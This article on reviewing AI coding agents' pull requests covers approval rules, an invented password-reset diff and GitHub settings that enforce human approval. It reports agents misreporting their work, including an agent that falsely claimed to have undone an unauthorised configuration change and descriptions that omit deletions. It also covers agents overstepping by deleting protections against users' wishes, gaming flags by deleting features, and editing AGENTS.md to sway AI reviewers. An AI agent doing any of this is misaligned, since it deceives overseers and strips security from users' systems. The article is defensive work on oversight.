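GitHub's Security Lab uses AI agents to look for vulnerabilities in open-source projects, but a researcher checks every report before sending it. Each report includes a working demonstration of the problem, Peter Stöckli of the lab says in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026). The researchers also answer the maintainers' questions and help test a fix. Maintainers fix 95% of the problems the lab reports.

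That rate suggests that maintainers will act on AI findings if somebody else has checked them first. It doesn't measure the agents' accuracy, because the researchers have already discarded the false alarms. GitHub tries to handle false alarms itself, whereas a kernel maintainer who receives Sashiko's comments has to separate them from the real problems.

Stöckli considers language models especially good at detecting inconsistencies, such as an access check that is missing on one web address but present on similar ones. This could help with reviewing deletions. If an agent removed the `Documents` class described in the previous section and did not add an ownership check to one of the three pages, a model that compared the pages might well detect the omission. But none of these projects has reported how often its AI reviewer catches a deletion that removes a protection.

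### Three approval rules

A team can require a person to approve every removal, require approval only for risky ones, or delete code automatically, using monitoring to find mistakes and rollback (restoring the previous version) to undo them.

| Rule | Facts that favour it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | There are few removals, and the approvers know the code | Approvers get tired and stop reading |
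| Approve by risk | There are many removals, and the team can tell which are dangerous | The team puts a dangerous removal in the safe group |
| Delete automatically | The team can see all use of the code, and can detect and undo a mistake quickly | A protection disappears and nothing appears to break |

The value of a review depends on what a mistake would cost and whether the reviewer would notice it:

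```
value of a review = chance that the deletion is wrong
                    × chance that the reviewer notices
                    × harm that this prevents
```

As an illustration, suppose 1 in 200 proposed deletions is wrong. A careful reviewer notices half of the wrong ones, and a reviewer who approves by habit notices 5%:

| Harm if the deletion is wrong | Value of a careful review | Value of a habitual approval |
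|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (restoring an export format) | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| $100,000 (a long outage) | $250 | $25 |
| $1 million (a lost protection) | $2,500 | $250 |

If a careful review costs $25 in engineer time, it is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than $10,000. Reviewing the removal of an export format would cost ten times what it saves, but reviewing a change to a login check is clearly worthwhile, even if the reviewer isn't very attentive.

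#### Approving by risk

Whether a person should review every removal or only the risky ones depends mostly on how much the extra reviews reduce reviewers' attention. Suppose reviewers notice 5% of wrong deletions when they have to approve everything, and 50% when they see only the removals sorted as risky. Sorting then catches more wrong deletions as long as it sends more than a tenth of them to a person. If reviewers would notice 50% either way, reviewing everything catches more, because sorting always leaves some wrong deletions unreviewed.

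Whether a person needs to approve a removal should depend on what the code does and how good the evidence is that it's unused. A removal is risky if it touches keys, permissions, stored data or payments, if the program can choose functions by name while it runs, or if people outside the team may use the code. Removing an unused variable inside one function is usually safe, as long as calculating its value has no other effect.

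Meta already sorts changes by risk in another situation, the code freeze, when a company holds back most changes to avoid breaking something. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes how risk models are used there to decide which changes can go ahead during a freeze.

Requiring approval only for removals proposed by agents works only if the team knows which changes came from agents. In October 2026, the Linux maintainers decided to drop their requirement to label AI-assisted changes, so such a rule would be hard to enforce there. It would also exempt human mistakes such as the one at Debian.

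#### Deleting automatically

Google and Meta have unusually good conditions for deleting code automatically. They keep most of their code in systems they control, can log how people use it, and can quickly release a correction. Before releasing a change, Meta runs automated tests, trials by staff and canary tests, which try the change on a small part of the system first. Engineers then watch the logs for problems.

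The Linux developers have almost none of this. They can't see who uses a driver, and some users update so rarely that the developers might not hear about a mistaken deletion for months. Asking people before deleting a driver is slow, but it's one of the few ways to find its users.

Even excellent monitoring can miss the removal of a security check. If somebody deletes `check_payroll`, the canary test passes and the logs show no errors. A team can detect the loss only if it has planned for it, for example by setting up a test that regularly tries to open the page it protects from an account without access. Automatic deletion is therefore a poor choice for code that enforces a security rule, however quickly the team can restore it.

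#### What an ordinary team should do

Most teams don't have Meta's logs or make as many deletions as Google. A person usually reads an agent's pull request anyway, so approving the removals in it takes only a little longer. For these teams, it is sensible to require a person to approve every removal until reviewers can no longer keep up. Reviewers can then let a tool merge the safest removals, such as unused imports with no side effects, and review the rest themselves.

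A team can also test whether its reviewers are still paying attention by occasionally adding a clearly wrong removal to the review queue, blocking it from being merged, and recording whether the reviewer objects. If reviewers approve most of these, their approval isn't providing much protection, and the team should send them fewer removals or find better reviewers.

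## How to review an agent's change before it is merged

Even an attentive reviewer needs to know what to look for. The procedure below has eight steps. Tools or an AI reviewer can do most of the searching, and a person decides what to do about each result. The procedure as a whole is untested, but some of the steps target mistakes that researchers have measured:

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
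| 1. Compare the change with the request | Counts of agents' descriptions that don't match their changes |
| 2. List new entry points, settings and dependencies | Mostly judgement, since a bad addition can do a lot of harm |
| 3. Search for existing code that does the same job | Measurements of duplication, and reviewers' own comments |
| 4. Flag symbols that nothing refers to | Scans of agents' merged code |
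| 5. Question each new layer | Judgement |
| 6. Examine every deleted check and test | Documented cases, but no good estimate of how often agents delete a check that matters |
| 7. Put removals of older code in a separate pull request | Judgement |
| 8. Record the approver's decision and reason | Judgement |

An entry point is any place where outside input enters a program, such as a web address. A symbol is the name of a function, class or variable.

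### An invented example

Suppose a website emails each new user a six-digit code, which the user types into a page to confirm their address. The code expires after 30 minutes. A developer asks a coding agent to add password-reset emails that use the same page and the same kind of code. The agent opens a pull request with the changes below, which are simplified. Lines with a plus sign are new, the line with a minus sign was deleted, and the rest are unchanged.

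```diff
 def check_token(user, code):
     return code == user.code and now() < user.code_expires

 def enter_code(user, code, purpose):
-    limit_attempts(user, per_hour=5)
     if purpose == "confirm" and check_token(user, code):
         return confirm_email(user)
+    if purpose == "reset" and reset_token_ok(user, code):
+        return choose_password(user)

+def reset_token_ok(user, code):
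+    return code == user.code

+class MailerFactory:
+    def create(self):
+        return SmtpMailer()

+def send_reset_email(user):     # the new "Forgot your password?" page calls this
+    MailerFactory().create().send(user.email, new_code(user))

+@route("/debug/last-code")
+def last_code(email):
+    return find_user(email).code
```

The agent's description of the change is: "Adds password-reset emails. Removes a rate limit that duplicates the web server's. All tests pass."

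### Comparing the change with the request

The request needs a way to send the code, a check when the user enters it, and a way to choose a new password. The approver can match most of the new lines to one of these. The factory, the debugging address and the deleted limit don't match anything in the request, so the agent has to justify them.

The approver should compare the request with both the changed lines and the agent's description, which here leaves out the debugging address. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 pull requests from agents on simple signals, such as whether a description that mentions tests comes with changes to test files. The score flagged 1.7% as bad mismatches, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. These figures are rough because, in a sample the researchers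 checked by hand, the score missed 45% of the bad mismatches and about a quarter of its flags were wrong.

In the same study, 45.4% of the 432 partial or complete mismatches between description and code involved descriptions that claimed changes the agent hadn't made. In 22.0%, the description left out significant changes, and this rose to 40.5% for refactoring. When an agent deletes code, omissions are more dangerous than false claims, because a reviewer who looks for a promised change will notice that it's missing but has no reason to look for a deletion that the description doesn't mention.

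Reviewers also need to check an agent's claims that it has corrected its own work. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) catalogues coding agents' failures, including a case in which an agent repeatedly claimed to have reversed an unauthorised configuration change when it had not.

### Listing new ways in

A tool can list the program's web addresses before and after the change and report the difference. Here it finds two new ones. The developer asked for the "Forgot your password?" page, so only the other needs a flag:

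```
Flag:      new entry point, /debug/last-code
Evidence:  no login check runs before it
           it returns a user's current code
           no page links to it, and the request doesn't mention it
```

The approver tells the agent to delete it, because anyone who knew a user's email address could request a reset, read the reset code at this URL and take over the account.

Leftovers from debugging are rare, at least in the successful bug fixes that Goel and colleagues examined, but they are worth looking for because even one can do damage. Anthropic's study of needless exposure also suggests paying most attention to code that runs before a user logs in.

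New settings and dependencies belong on the same list. GitHub, a website where many teams store and review code, has a Copilot agent that can write changes there. GitHub says the agent checks new packages against a database of malicious and vulnerable ones, but this check doesn't show whether the project needs them. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* also advises reviewers to look especially carefully at changes to workflow files, which control the automated jobs that run on a project's code. Those jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets.

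### Searching for code that already does the job

A search for functions similar to the new ones should turn up `check_token`:

```
Flag:      reset_token_ok may duplicate check_token
Evidence:  both compare the code with user.code
           only check_token tests whether the code has expired
           (show both functions side by side)
```

The approver asks the agent to call `check_token` instead. A similarity score alone would not have been enough evidence, because the vulnerability is in how the two functions differ.

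The agent's tests passed because they covered a correct code and a wrong one, but not an old one. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that the best models it tested mostly wrote tests for what a function should do and rarely for what it should not do. In one task, GPT-5.4's test still passed after the researchers replaced the entire body of a function with `return 0`. The approver therefore also asks for a test that enters a code after 31 minutes and checks that the website refuses it.

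Reviewers already do some of this searching. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) examined 92,042 reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named an existing part of the project outside the change. For example, one reviewer recommended an existing function in another file for evaluating data in batches. The odds of such a comment rose by 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files, perhaps because larger projects contain more that an author can overlook.

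The true share is probably higher than 6.5%, because Farrag's program missed many references. But the count includes references made for any reason, and it doesn't measure how often reviewers overlooked a duplicate. The pattern was similar in people's pull requests, so the search is worth doing whether a person or an agent wrote the change.

### Unused symbols and extra layers

A linter reports nothing in the example. None of the four problems is dead code, because the program can call every new function, including `last_code`, which the web framework calls when somebody visits its address. A team that ran only a dead-code tool would therefore merge all four problems.

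The step is still worth including because it takes almost no effort. In the merged bug fixes that Cynthia and colleagues scanned, 114 of the 1,059 maintenance warnings were for unused function parameters. A flag for unused code should include the search method, because a plain search misses names that a program builds while it runs.

The factory needs a different sort of flag:

```
Flag:      MailerFactory can create only one thing, SmtpMailer
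Evidence:  one caller
           create() doesn't check, limit or record anything
           the request doesn't mention a second way to send email
```

The layer enforces nothing and only one function relies on it, so the approver asks the agent to use `SmtpMailer()` directly. If the team planned to add another email provider next month, keeping the factory would be reasonable. An approver who is short of time could also approve the change with the factory in place, since it doesn't affect security.

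### Examining deleted checks and tests

The deleted rate limit is the hardest of the four to judge, because the agent gave a plausible reason for removing it. An AI reviewer should look up both limits and the history of the deleted line:

```
Flag:      deleted check, limit_attempts(user, per_hour=5)
Reason:    "duplicates the web server's"
Evidence:  the web server allows 100 requests a minute per internet address
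           the deleted line allowed 5 attempts an hour per account
           a developer added it after someone guessed a user's code
           no test fails without it
```

The two limits count different things. Suppose an attacker requests a reset for someone else's account and guesses the code from one internet address, never trying the same number twice. There are a million possible codes. If the user doesn't request a new one, the attacker's chance of success depends on which protections remain:

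| Protections on the code | Guesses the attacker can make | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry and attempt limit | 5 before the code expires | 0.0005% |
| Expiry only | 3,000 before the code expires | 0.3% |
| Attempt limit only | 43,800 in a year | 4.4% in a year |
| Neither | 1,000,000 in seven days | 100% |

The agent's version is in the last row because it removed the limit and left out the expiry. Restoring the expiry alone wouldn't make the deletion safe, because an attacker with 100 internet addresses could still make 300,000 guesses before the code expired, a 30% chance of success. The approver rejects the deletion and asks for a test that checks that the sixth attempt in an hour fails.

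Agents do delete protections like this, though nobody seems to have a good estimate of how often. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* lists a case where an agent deleted a filter for offensive usernames against the user's wishes. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted mistakes in pull requests and had agents repair them. In two of the Python pull requests, a validator, which checks that data is acceptable, broke a rule about which parts of the project could depend on which. In 21 of the 202 repairs to Python code, the agent satisfied the rule by removing the behaviour the pull request had added, for example by deleting the validator without applying the check anywhere else.

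Deleted tests deserve the same attention, since a missing check can go unnoticed without the test that covers it. Agents don't seem especially prone to deleting tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. For changes of the same size in the same project, the odds that a pull request deleted tests were 23–49% lower if an agent had taken part. The reason to check deleted tests is therefore how much harm one deletion can do.

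### Moving removals out and sending the change back

If the developer who asked for the feature still thinks the rate limit is unnecessary, its removal should go in a separate pull request with a title that mentions the limit. People who know why the limit exists are then more likely to notice, and the team can restore it later without losing password resets. Lunn split up the Linux driver removals for much the same reason.

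An exception is old code that the new code replaces. If the agent had written a better `check_token` and switched every caller to it, keeping the old one would leave a duplicate. The agent should delete the old function in the same pull request or in one that follows immediately.

An approver will usually send the flags back to the agent, and the way the agent responds can cause new problems. Wynter gave three Anthropic models 25 pull requests with planted mistakes, five times each, under several conditions. In one, the agent had to review the change and fix whatever it found. In the others, a commercial checker told it where each mistake was and what a repair should achieve. The agents often got rid of a mistake by deleting or emptying a file that the pull request had added:

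| Model | Working alone | With the checker's findings | With findings and a warning about deleted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 of 125 | 19 of 125 | 7 of 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 of 125 | 29 of 125 | 2 of 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 of 125 | 17 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

The most capable model deleted the most when it worked alone. In the password-reset example, an agent could clear the flag about the duplicate check by deleting the whole reset feature. The approver should therefore repeat the steps on the new version, starting by checking whether it still does what the developer asked for.

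Specific findings also made the repairs much better. With findings and the warning, Fable produced a repair that compiled and kept the feature in 93% of runs, compared with 45% when it worked alone. But the findings need to list every place that needs fixing. In one pull request, the checker reported only one of four broken calls, and in four of five runs Haiku fixed only that one.

Asking an agent to look over its work again is less useful. When Wynter gave the agents five correct pull requests and told them to fix any problems, they changed the code in 64–100% of runs, depending on the model. Wynter's company sells the checker. The agents that received findings also had narrower instructions, so some of the improvement may have come from the instructions. Unlike most real agents, the agents in the study couldn't compile code or run tests.

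### Recording the decision

For the rate limit, the record could be as short as this:

```
Proposal:   remove the attempt limit from enter_code
Decision:   rejected by R. Silva
Reason:     it limits guesses per account; the web server's limit
            is per internet address and doesn't replace it
Reconsider: if we switch to codes too long to guess
```

Without a record, the next agent to read `enter_code` may propose the same deletion, and the next approver may not know why it's wrong. Google's list of exceptions for Sensenmann serves the same purpose as such a record. A short comment beside the line helps too, because agents read the code and may never see the old pull request.

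Each commit by GitHub's Copilot agent automatically names the person who asked for the work and links to a log of what the agent did. In August 2026, GitHub also began letting people give a reason when they close one of Copilot's review comments (GitHub, 2026). Nobody appears to have measured whether such records prevent mistakes.

### Predicting which code reviewers will delete

A tool could also try to predict which new functions a reviewer will delete. Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues tested this in *What to Cut?* (February 2026) on 1,664 merged pull requests that agents had written for Python projects. The agents had added 12,343 methods (functions, including those that belong to a class), and 323 were gone by the merge. Excluding those that disappeared because somebody deleted the whole file, reviewers and agents deleted 1.6% of the new methods during review.

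The researchers measured 23 features of each method, such as its length, its complexity and the number of words in its name. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict which methods were deleted. Deleted methods tended to be longer and to have longer names.

The model had a recall of 82.5%, which means that it flagged 82.5% of the methods that were later deleted. Its precision was 4.9%, meaning that 4.9% of its flags were right. Together with the base rate of 1.6%, these figures show what a reviewer would face with 1,000 new methods:

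```
deleted during review  = 1,000 × 1.6%    = 16
deleted and flagged    = 16 × 82.5%      ≈ 13
all flags              = 13.2 / 4.9%     ≈ 270
```

| | Deleted during review | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 13 | 257 | 270 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 727 | 730 |
| Total | 16 | 984 | 1,000 |

A reviewer who spent two minutes on each flag would need nine hours to find 13 methods to delete. A tool that deleted every flagged method would also remove about 257 that the reviewers kept.

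The predictions could still help a reviewer decide what to read first. The model flags 27% of methods, including most of those that reviewers deleted, and a flagged method is about 12 times as likely to be deleted as an unflagged one. Flags would be right more often in pull requests that need changes, where 6.0% of methods are deleted. If the model had the same error rates there as it does overall, about one flag in six would be right.

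Even so, the model predicts what reviewers do, which is different from what a project needs. Reviewers may delete a useful method because the requirements changed, or keep a duplicate because they didn't notice it. The model also evaluates each method separately, so it can't detect that another function does the same job. It would probably not have flagged `reset_token_ok`, which is short and has a short name.

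Watanabe and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict which methods would be deleted. It found only 2.6% of the deleted methods, and its flags were right less often than random guesses. It predicted that one method would survive because the code was readable and followed good practice, but the method was deleted. GPT-4o is an old model and was given only each method's own code, so this result is a poor guide to what AI reviewers can do now.

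### Settings that require a person's approval

A written rule that people must review every change is easy to ignore. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Other AI agents were the only reviewers for another 23%, leaving 16% with a recorded human review. Some maintainers may have read a change without leaving a comment, but a team can't rely on that.

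Code-hosting sites can enforce the rule instead. On GitHub, a team can protect its main branch, which holds the shared codebase. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the team can then block a merge until a set number of people have approved it. Three related options are useful for agents' changes:

- **Dismiss old approvals.** If the agent changes the code after someone approves it, the approval no longer counts.
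- **Require resolved comments.** An open comment about a deleted check blocks the merge.
- **Do not allow bypassing.** Administrators are exempt from the rules by default, and this option removes the exemption. It matters if an agent works through an administrator's account.

A team can also require approval from a particular person or group for particular files, by listing them in a file called CODEOWNERS. For the website in the example, it might look like this:

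```
*             @web-team
/accounts/    @security-team
/.github/     @security-team
/AGENTS.md    @security-team
```

The last matching line applies, so any change to the account code, including the rate limit, needs approval from one member of the security team. GitHub's *About code owners* recommends giving the CODEOWNERS file an owner too, which the third line does if the file is in the `.github` folder. GitHub uses the version of this file on the branch the change would modify, so an agent can't change who has to approve a pull request by editing the file in that same pull request.

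The last line is there because an agent can change how an AI reviewer judges its work. GitHub says that Copilot's code reviewer reads its instructions from the branch with the proposed changes, in files such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`. If the agent has edited one of these files, a person should look at that edit first.

#### Stopping agents from approving changes

GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* states that authors can't approve their own pull requests. GitHub's Copilot agent can't approve or merge its own work either, and approval from the person who gave it the task doesn't count, so someone else has to approve the change. Many other agents open pull requests through a developer's account, as Farrag notes, and that developer counts as the author. If an agent has its own account, the team should make sure the developer who gave it the task isn't the only approver.

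There are other ways for software to supply the approval:

| Possible gap | What to do |
|---|---|
| Copilot's code reviewer approves the change | Leave this option off, or limit it to low-risk files |
| An automated workflow approves the change | Turn off approvals by GitHub Actions |
| An app has permission to bypass the rules | Keep agents off the bypass list |

The first of these is new. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the required number of approvals. The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. A team that requires a person to approve every removal should leave the option off for code. The setting for automated workflows is older. When GitHub (2022) introduced it, workflows could still approve changes by default, so administrators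 should check what their organisation allows.

GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes another rule, still in preview, which blocks a merge if test coverage falls by more than a chosen amount. It could catch an agent that deletes a large group of tests. It would probably miss an agent that deletes a single test for the rate limit, because that would hardly change total coverage.

Organisations that want a stricter standard can use SLSA, a set of security requirements for producing software. At the highest level for source code, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted persons, defined as humans, to agree to every change, including edits made during review. If an agent submits a change under its own identity, two people must therefore review it. An organisation can exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates dependencies, but only if no one can alter the robot's code or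 identity alone. A coding agent that follows one developer's instructions is a poor candidate for that exemption.
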